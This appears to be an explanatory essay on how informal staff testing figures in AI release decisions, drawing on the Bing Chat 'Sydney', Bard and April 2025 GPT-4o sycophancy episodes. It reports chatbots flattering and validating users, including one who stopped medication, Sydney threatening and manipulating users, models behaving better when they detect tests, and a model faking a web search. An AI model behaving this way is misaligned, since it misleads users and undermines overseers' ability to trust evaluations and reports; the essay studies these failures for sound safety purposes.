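# Informal user testing as a gate on AI model releases

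## How AI models are tested before release

Before a company releases a new AI model, it tests what the model can do and how it behaves. Much of this testing is formal, meaning that the company runs the model on a prepared set of prompts and scores the answers. The company also tests informally by having staff, and sometimes invited outsiders, talk to the model at length and report their impressions.

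Measured results can conflict with testers' impressions. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide whether to release an update to its model GPT-4o. Its scores were good and a small trial with real users had gone well, but a few experienced testers said the model felt wrong, though they could not quantify the problem. OpenAI released the update, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is its account of the episode.

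People disagree about how much power informal testers should have over a release. A *release gate* is a check that stops the release if the model fails it, while an *advisory check* only informs whoever decides. Testers can err by objecting to a sound model (a *false alarm*) or by failing to object to a defective one (a *miss*). Making their objections binding makes false alarms more harmful, because each one then delays a sound model, but it does not by itself reduce misses.

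Hands-on testers often notice a *personality shift*, a change between model versions in tone, manner or attitude to the user. The best-known kind is a rise in *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when that means saying something untrue or acting against the users' interests.

### Why a model's personality changes between versions

A language model starts out as a "base model", a program that predicts how a text will continue. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, it has no default personality at that stage and imitates the author of whatever text it receives. Developers then give it a steady character, first by training it on examples of good answers and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the developer rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.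 The score used for this is called a *reward signal*. To get ratings for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank answers.

Current models learn from several reward signals at once. OpenAI lists signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. The choice and weighting of these signals shape the model and largely determine its personality, so an engineer who adds a signal for another purpose can change that personality by accident.

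Testing each change separately can miss sycophancy that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan, and the main reward signal favours a candid answer over flattery by 3 points. Two teams each propose a change that adds a signal favouring flattery by 2 points. With either change alone, the candid answer still wins by a point, but with both, flattery wins by a point and training pushes the model towards it wherever a similar choice comes up. In its early assessment of the April 2025 update, OpenAI similarly said that changes that had looked beneficial individually may together have weakened the signal that was holding sycophancy in check.

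Such accidents could happen often. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Many of them combined minor adjustments that its staff had tested separately. Only tests of the combined model can show how the adjustments act together.

### The checks a candidate goes through

Developers run their checks in different orders, and some checks run at the same time. The sequence below follows OpenAI's practice where the company has described it.

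An **offline evaluation** is a scored test on a prepared set of prompts, run before users see the model. The developer's own staff run it early because it is easy to repeat, and they can compare its score with the previous version's. OpenAI's sets in 2025 covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. The company treated the results as a proxy for usefulness and called only its safety tests "blocking", so a disappointing offline score was one factor in the release decision.

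*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), identifies three weaknesses of prepared prompt sets: the prompts cover too little of what users do, they over-represent difficult or hostile requests, and models can often tell that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with users.

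**Safety evaluations** apply much the same method to questions of harm, and they are the clearest example of a release gate. In 2025, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (confident invention of facts), but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Developers publish many such results in a *system card*, a document that reports their tests of a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, included sycophancy in its alignment assessment. The inclusion of a behaviour in a system card does not necessarily mean that a bad result would have delayed the release.

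**Red teaming** means deliberately trying to make a model do what it should refuse. Staff, outside specialists and, increasingly, other AI systems carry it out. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used human experts, external testers and over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Red teaming produces a list of specific failures that engineers can reproduce, fix and retest. OpenAI says it has always counted in the company's final decisions. But red teams mostly look for harms that someone has already identified, and sycophancy can appear without an attack, when an ordinary person asks for an opinion.

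AI systems can also test a model's ordinary behaviour. In an *automated behavioural audit*, one system holds many simulated conversations with the model and another scores the model's behaviour.

In **hands-on testing**, the informal part of the process, experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI calls this the *vibe check*. It describes the testers as model designers who have internalised the Model Spec, and admits "an element of judgment and taste" in their work. They mostly produce impressions and examples, and seldom figures. In April 2025 the check was advisory.

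People outside the laboratories also test models informally. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) define vibe-testing as evaluation in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. Of the 51 people they surveyed, 82% had done it, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The sample was small and almost entirely technical, so the percentages do not generalize to the public.

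The same researchers tested whether adapting the questions to the user changes which model is preferred. They rewrote standard coding problems in the style of four kinds of user and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. When judged for a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat the older GPT-4o in only 9% of comparisons on the original wording, 8% on neutral paraphrases and 94% on the personalised wording. Agreement between human and machine judges was low on the personalised prompts, so the size of the swing is doubtful. Still, tests with a fixed set of prompts may not rank two models the same way as a person using them for a purpose would.

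In an **A/B test**, some users get the new model and others the old one, and the developer compares their ratings and usage. OpenAI runs a small A/B test after its safety checks and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. It doesn't publish a minimum score for launch, but a good result can still be the deciding factor, as it was in April 2025. The test is also a small release, because its participants are exposed to any faults the model has.

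In **pilot use**, staff or selected partners use an unreleased model in their ordinary work. This can reveal things that a short conversation doesn't, such as how the model behaves over a long task. OpenAI collected feedback on real use cases from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

Staff use the most capable models well before the public does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places internal deployment between research in sealed-off environments and external release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that can find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step. It describes alignment evaluations that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before more staff could use the model as a coding agent. A gate at this stage protects the company's own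 systems, but whether complaints from staff can then stop the public release is a separate question.

### Three groups of people called "users"

Reports of pre-release testing often say that "users" liked or disliked a model, and the word covers people in very different positions.

Trained staff know the previous version of the model and how the new one is meant to behave, so they can notice changes in manner that a newcomer would miss. They choose their own questions and can explain their objections. But there are few of them, and they have spent years looking at similar products.

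Invited outside testers try the model on tasks that staff would not think of. But red teamers are looking for ways around the safeguards, and early-access partners mainly want to know whether the model can do the work they need, so neither group has a particular reason to report that the model has become a little too agreeable.

Ordinary users in an A/B test are the largest group of testers, and they use the model in real conversations. However, the developer mostly receives clicks and counts. A user may click thumbs-up because they enjoyed being flattered, and the total doesn't distinguish that click from one given for a correct answer.

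### How much a few conversations can show

Suppose a behaviour appears in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that one conversation does not show it is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent conversations all fail to show it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Informal testers can easily notice a major change in a model's personality. If the change appears in 20% of conversations, they have an 89% chance of seeing it in ten conversations. If it appears in 2%, they have only a 45% chance of seeing it in thirty. If it appears in 0.01%, or one conversation in ten thousand, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, more than any group of colleagues will have in a few days of chatting with the model.

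Silence from a small test is accordingly weak evidence. Thirty conversations without a fault are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a fault in nearly one conversation in ten. A sighting tells the developer more. A one-in-ten-thousand behaviour has only a 0.1% chance of turning up in ten randomly chosen conversations, so a tester who meets a given oddity that early has probably met a common one. (Probably, because a model has many possible oddities and some rare one may surface by luck.)

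Rare faults matter more when a model is used at scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also let the risk vary between queries. If query *i* produces the behaviour with probability *pᵢ*, the probability of at least one occurrence is 1 minus the product of the (1 − *pᵢ*) terms, and a few dangerous queries can account for most of that probability. OpenAI encountered a rare fault called "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues measured it in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. At that rate, a random sample would need about 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance of containing at least one case.

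Skilled testers' main advantage is that they choose what to test instead of sampling at random. Suppose a model flatters users in a fifth of the conversations where they confide a grand plan, and such conversations make up 1% of all traffic. Ten random conversations would have a 2% chance of showing the flaw, while ten about grand plans would have an 89% chance. Choosing topics becomes a handicap when no tester thinks of grand plans, because further conversations about code or cookery add almost nothing to the chance of finding the flaw.

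The formula also covers only whether a behaviour appears, and a tester may see it without recognising it as a fault. For example, a warm compliment looks like good manners the first time. If a behaviour appears in 20% of conversations and testers recognise it as a fault in only one of four appearances, the effective rate is 5%, and the probability that ten conversations lead to a report falls from 89% to 40%.

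Older research on software suggests that people often see a problem without recognising it. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped sessions of people using a program. Together they detected 93 problems. All four evaluators detected only 20% of these, and only one evaluator detected each of another 46%. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found marked disagreement among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and over severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. These studies covered software interfaces, where problems tend to leave visible traces, such as a user who cannot find a button. Evaluators are unlikely to agree more about whether a chatbot's tone is wrong. If only one tester out of four objects, the fault could still be real, and the silence of the other three is weaker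 evidence against it than it seems.

The remaining assumption is that the conversations are independent, which fails when testers think alike. If three colleagues each ask a model the same ten questions, and the behaviour depends wholly on the question, their thirty conversations reveal no more than ten would. For a behaviour with a rate of 2%, the chance of seeing it falls from 45% to 18%. Testers who share an idea of good behaviour are also likely to excuse the same problems, so extra testers add less to the chance of recognising one.

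## Bing Chat and Bard: early warnings that did not stop a launch

Microsoft launched its chatbot Bing Chat in February 2023, and Google launched Bard in March. Before launch, people who had tried each chatbot had complained in writing, some in very strong terms.

Microsoft and Google were both in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, because a chatbot that answers questions competes directly with a search engine. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and planned to build OpenAI's technology into its own search engine, Bing. Google, whose main business is search, had no comparable product for consumers, and in December its leaders declared a "code red".

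### The trial in India

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 under the code name Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on the company's support forum that Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. According to Mollman (2023), when Gupta mentioned reporting the chatbot, it answered "You cannot report me to anyone" and added "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but they closely resembled those other users received three months later.

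Another user besides Gupta wrote on the forum that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely" (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). The customer service representative who replied did not understand the post and asked whether it concerned Bing. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another line from the November thread, where the chatbot told its user, "You cannot feedback me anything." The forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread survives.

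These complaints apparently never reached the people in charge of the product. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The users in India had recognised the fault and described it accurately, so the failure was Microsoft's.

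A few posts from a year-long trial aren't enough to establish how common the fault was. Most people who encounter a rude chatbot probably don't report it, but very few may have encountered one. Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but she blames them for not expecting the problem. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within 24 hours of its release because it was posting racist and sexist abuse.

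### Sydney meets the public

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and gave access to a limited group of users. By the middle of the following week, a Reddit forum was full of users' stories of the chatbot scolding, lying to or confusing them, according to an AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2023).

The best-known conversation was a two-hour one with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. The chatbot said that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him, and that he was not happily married. According to Understanding AI, the chatbot also said that it wanted to hack other computers and urged him to leave his wife.

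Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, blamed the length of such conversations, writing that very long sessions could confuse the model and lead to answers "in a tone that we did not intend". The company limited conversations to five turns, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Business Today (2023) reported that Microsoft then needed several months of work before people could hold long conversations without unexpected outbursts.

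Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft had done a good deal of lab work, and its president, Brad Smith, described researchers, policy experts and engineers studying potential harms and developing ways to measure them. Even if Scott was right about the lab, Microsoft had also run a trial with real users, and at least two of them had reported hostile behaviour or asked for the bot's removal. A member of staff could also have talked to the chatbot for two hours in the lab, as Roose did.

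### Why short tests missed the behaviour

Even after training, a chatbot works by continuing a text that includes the whole conversation so far. At the start, the developer's instructions and the model's training dominate, and they favour a polite assistant. After an hour of quarrelling or flirting, much of the text is quarrelling or flirting, and the model may continue in the same way. According to Understanding AI, a long interaction can pull a model out of its assistant character if the model's connection to that character is too weak.

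Many short conversations can miss a problem that one long conversation might reveal. Suppose a chatbot never turns hostile in its first 15 turns, then has a 5% chance of doing so at each later turn. A tester who holds only five-turn conversations will see nothing wrong, whether they hold six or six hundred. One 30-turn conversation takes no more typing than six of those, but it includes 15 risky turns, which give a 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, chance of at least one hostile reply.

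The same example explains why the five-turn limit worked so quickly. It stopped every conversation before the risk began, without improving the model. It also took away the long conversations that some people wanted from a chatbot.

The length of the conversations was probably not the only cause. Gupta said that Sydney became rude after an unwelcome comparison, and many of the Reddit complaints were about the chatbot denying obvious facts and scolding people who corrected it. To find such behaviour, a tester has to be willing to argue with the chatbot as well as keep the conversation going. Staff checking a search engine would normally ask it to find things, and would have little reason to argue once they had an answer.

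Long conversations remained a problem well after 2023. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the Bing episode started a discussion inside OpenAI about how models might manipulate people. Yet in August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That October, Nina Vasan, who directs a laboratory at Stanford University, helped compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. She found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still could not pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges.

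### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. According to a Microsoft policy document, a model needed the board's review before its first release if it reached a capability threshold the two companies had defined. The document dates the board's processes to 2021 and lists GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing, among the models reviewed.

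Several people have said that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. The claim became widely known through a New York Times article in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said colleagues had told him about the missing approval. He added that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

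Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this at the time. He said the tests in India had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and he gave it when he and other former staff were accusing OpenAI of recklessness. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called it the only specific complaint he made in the article.

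*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a later book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who drew on insiders. In her account, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell OpenAI's directors. She also writes that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that one director later learned it had approved only one. Windows Central gives the same version of the India test and credits the Wall Street Journal, so it probably rests on Hagey's reporting and isn't separate confirmation.

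In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Courthouse News reported that she cited the launch of test versions in India without initial safety or board approval as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the dispute was about the company's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened in India.

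There was probably a trial without approval. It is less clear that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. In February 2023, Microsoft described Sydney as a feature "based on earlier models". If one of those models wrote the replies she received, her complaint was about a predecessor of the product, over which the joint board may have had no authority.

Approval before the trial might not have helped much, because the board would have met before any users in India had complained. The later review, before the February launch, could have used their reports. By Shaw's account, the reviewers approved the product. Even a board with the power to stop a release will approve a defective model if nobody shows it the evidence.

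The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly, because reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Siasat Daily's summary of the report, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. The warning was only advisory, and OpenAI was in an awkward position to press it because it was Microsoft's supplier and, with ChatGPT, its competitor.

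### Bard and the staff who tested it

At Google, the warnings reached far more people. The fullest account is Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before its launch. One called it "a pathological liar" and another found it "cringe-worthy". Others said that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. These last two complaints were much easier to check than the remark two years later that GPT-4o felt off, because anyone at Google could have asked Bard the same questions and shown the answers to an expert.

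In February, an employee posted in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong, but the group had no authority over the product.

In a formal risk evaluation in March, members of the team under Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the reviewers. Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a "limited experimental launch" appropriate, with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

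The two accounts differ over who made the decision, but in both, the reviewers objected and Google launched Bard anyway. Neither suggests that anyone toned down the list of risks. If Gennai's version is correct, the leaders read a longer list than the reviewers had written and still chose to proceed. The reviewers reported the problems to the right people but had no power to veto the launch.

Google did have requirements that worked more like gates. It scored its products for readiness in several categories, and child safety still required 100%. But the company was prepared to lower the threshold for "fairness", its term for reducing bias, to release products faster. At a meeting in December, shortly after the code red, Gennai told her team that fairness might need only "80, 85 percent, or something" for a launch.

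The ethics staff had little authority to resist the launch. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google's cloud business and a few sensitive areas. Workers said the people responsible for safety had orders not to get in the way of the new AI tools or try to kill them. Employees also said Google's leaders believed the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment", as it did with Bard.

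Google's spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that worked on it. Some employees considered the safety checks sufficient and thought Bard safer than rival chatbots. Others wanted to release new technology early so that public feedback could improve it. Delay also had a commercial cost, and by April Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google search with Bing on its devices.

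Whether the reviewers' objection was correct or a false alarm depends on the standard used to judge it. Every chatbot of the time sometimes invented facts, so a rule against releasing any model that did so would have blocked them all. The leaders could reasonably treat ordinary errors as a known weakness and warn users about them. That defence is much weaker for the advice on flying and diving, because beginners are the most likely to ask a chatbot how to dive and the least able to notice a dangerous answer.

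## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company overruling its own informal testers. The testers were experienced staff, and OpenAI knew of their doubts when it went ahead, whereas the early complaints about Sydney apparently never reached the people in charge at Microsoft.

Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts. OpenAI published its own on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries published theirs in the New York Times that November, after interviewing more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The two accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly the testers described the fault.

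### How OpenAI chose the candidate

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people returned to the chatbot daily or weekly had by then become an important measure for his team. When Turley began tracking usage closely in early 2023, some colleagues asked why usage mattered, because OpenAI had until then cared more about impressive demonstrations.

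OpenAI had been choosing updates partly by user preference for some time. An August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes* introduces a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, according to experiments and qualitative feedback. The company said it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring such changes in detail was still a research problem. OpenAI could therefore know that users preferred a version without knowing why.

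According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers working on the April update made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

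OpenAI wrote in its own account that the offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The account doesn't mention HH by name or describe any rival versions.

Choosing a model by A/B test can favour flattery even if nobody wants it to. Suppose several finalists are equally useful and differ only in how much they flatter. If users enjoy flattery, the most flattering finalist will win a large enough test, and the more versions the engineers enter, the more flattering the winner is likely to be.

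### The vibe check and the decision

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the check after describing the A/B test, so HH had probably already beaten the other finalists when the team gave its verdict. A team member told them the team had said HH felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the model tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised and agreed with users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

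OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. It says some testers did nevertheless indicate that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The company then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who made the decision. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, lists who authorised the release among the things OpenAI had yet to explain.

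The decision was easier to defend before the release. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, many of which suggested the new model was better. Researchers spend their careers trying to raise benchmark scores, so they tend to trust a measurement over a gut feeling. With so many measurements, they can also easily assume that they have covered everything important. Lambert adds that slightly odd models are common and can be very hard to diagnose, which makes relying on impressions feel risky.

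He also raises the possibility that HH was a far better assistant for most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, withholding it would have denied many users an improvement. OpenAI has not published results showing how much better HH was at ordinary tasks, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much those users would have lost.

### The release and the rollback

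OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It told users that the model was better at saving memories and solving technical problems, and that there were "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman wrote on X that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI gave no new benchmark scores because the improvements, which included better "vibes", were hard to quantify. OpenAI advertised these improvements without being able to measure them, but it had been unwilling to delay the release over a fault that it also could not measure.

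Users complained almost at once. By 26 April, Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heavy flattery) and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). ChatGPT told one user that a café serving soggy cereal "has potential". It also praised a deliberately absurd plan to sell "shit on a stick" as "genius", according to Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

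In one of the more worrying examples, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth, according to Georgetown Law. People shared these conversations because they were striking, so the examples show how bad the behaviour could be but are weak evidence of how often it occurred.

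OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Changing these instructions is much faster than retraining a model.

In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts. In the old one, OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and try to "match the user's vibe". In the new one, OpenAI told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

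This led to some confusion about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", and Willison at first blamed the line about matching the user's vibe. He later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed the line was not the cause and that other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new instructions only reduced the problem while the company prepared to bring back the previous model.

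The rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. That Monday, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find out what had gone wrong.

### How the training could have caused it

OpenAI blamed a combination of changes for weakening the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this feedback probably amplified the sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers. It also found that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

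Thumbs-up clicks can favour flattery even when most users don't like it. Suppose a candid answer and a flattering one are equally accurate, and almost nobody gives either a thumbs-down. If 1% of users click thumbs-up on the candid answer and 3% on the flattering one, training on those clicks favours flattery for everyone, even though at least 96% of users expressed no approval of either answer.

The clicks also come from the person who asked the question. Lambert cites a remark by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who has described their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good, unlike a paid rater who reads the same exchange.

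Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict which answers would get a thumbs-up. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one chosen by a person, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer without comparing it to another. He thinks the resulting score was too easy to raise, because a model trained on several rewards will optimize for the simplest one. Adding praise to an answer is much easier than making it more accurate, and praise works on almost any subject.

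Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the HH version of the model and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. According to Georgetown Law, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

User approval may also have entered the training through comparisons between answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used the users' choices to train updates to GPT-4o.

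All this evidence ultimately comes from OpenAI and its staff. The company called its explanation an "early assessment" and has not disclosed the weight of each signal or compared HH with a version trained without the new signal. The thumbs-up data is a plausible main cause, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery it produced.

Lambert reports that some respected people in AI suspected the change was deliberate. He disagrees, and says the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about how to keep users coming back. That may be true of the trainers, but Turley's product team was tracking whether users came back, and HH won the A/B test partly because they did, so a company can select for flattery without anyone in it intending to.

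### What each check could detect

The table sets out how the checks dealt with HH. The results come from OpenAI's account unless it names another source.

| Check | What it measured | What it reported about HH | Why it missed or caught the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared prompts | Generally good results | None of the tests used for releases tracked sycophancy |
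| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, with some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest scores of the candidates (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) | Flattery can harm ordinary users who have no bad intentions |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users liked the model, and returned to it more often (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) | Flattery can improve all these figures |
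| Vibe check | Experienced testers' judgement of how the model behaved | The model felt slightly off; it was too eager and too validating (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) | Testers noticed at least part of the fault, but their objection was only advisory |
| Monitoring after release | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals | Unacceptable behaviour by the third day after the release began | Users described the flattery openly, but only after it had reached them |

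The A/B test gave less reassurance than it seemed to, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then counted thumbs-up clicks to see whether users liked it. Those clicks would probably have risen whether the model had become more helpful or just more flattering. A larger trial would have measured the rise more precisely but would not have shown what caused it.

The return rate has a similar weakness. The Model Behavior team objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, and this eagerness may well bring people back the next day. If so, the same behaviour that the testers considered a fault improved HH's results in the A/B test.

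*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* goes further, arguing that such tests gradually select for models that hold on to their users, because usage is easier to measure than help and matters more to a company's earnings. The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the effect had been large by then. A decision to release or reject an update conveys only one bit of information, and choosing the best of eight candidates conveys only three, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model in response to scores on a great many answers. The A/B test therefore probably did little to create HH's flattery, and its main failure was that it gave OpenAI a reason to release HH.

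The most obvious missing test was one for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" and called for models to act as a firm sounding board when users wanted criticism of their work. OpenAI had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

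Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022 and that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none. OpenAI's staff were working on such tests but had not finished them.

OpenAI could have directly tested the part of its Model Spec that says the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A developer could ask a model the same factual question several times, with the user expressing a different opinion each time, and count how often the answer changes.

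Such a test might still have missed much of what was wrong with HH, because a model can give correct facts whatever the user believes and still call a terrible business plan genius. To measure that kind of flattery, a developer needs a standard for how much praise a plan deserves, or at least an earlier model's answers to the same plans for comparison. Even a good test would have changed the release decision only if OpenAI had been willing to act on a bad score.

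### How much the testers had noticed

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team found HH off and discussed its sycophancy. They don't report that anyone asked for the release to be stopped, so their investigation doesn't establish that the testers diagnosed the problem and management ignored them. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, goes further and says the team "warned against the release".

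The two main accounts may be compatible. Over-the-top validation is a form of sycophancy but also a matter of tone and style, so a tester's complaint about gushing language could fit either description. The team could also have discussed sycophancy on Slack without using the word in the formal test results. OpenAI denied only that testers explicitly flagged sycophancy as part of the hands-on testing.

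Both sides had reasons to remember the episode in a way that suited them. OpenAI looks less reckless if the warning was vague. The employees spoke to reporters months later, after HH had been widely ridiculed for flattery, and could honestly have remembered a general unease as a more precise concern. The Slack channel is stronger evidence than memory, because three employees mentioned it and it would contain dated messages. But the reporters didn't quote the messages or say whether the people who approved the release had read them.

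The testers probably noticed an important part of the fault, and some probably identified it as sycophancy. Nothing published shows that they foresaw its most serious effects, such as encouraging people to stop taking medication. OpenAI refers only to "some" of its testers, so it is unclear how many objected. The company also hasn't said how often testers had made similar complaints about updates that turned out to be sound, so we can't judge their reliability from this one correct objection.

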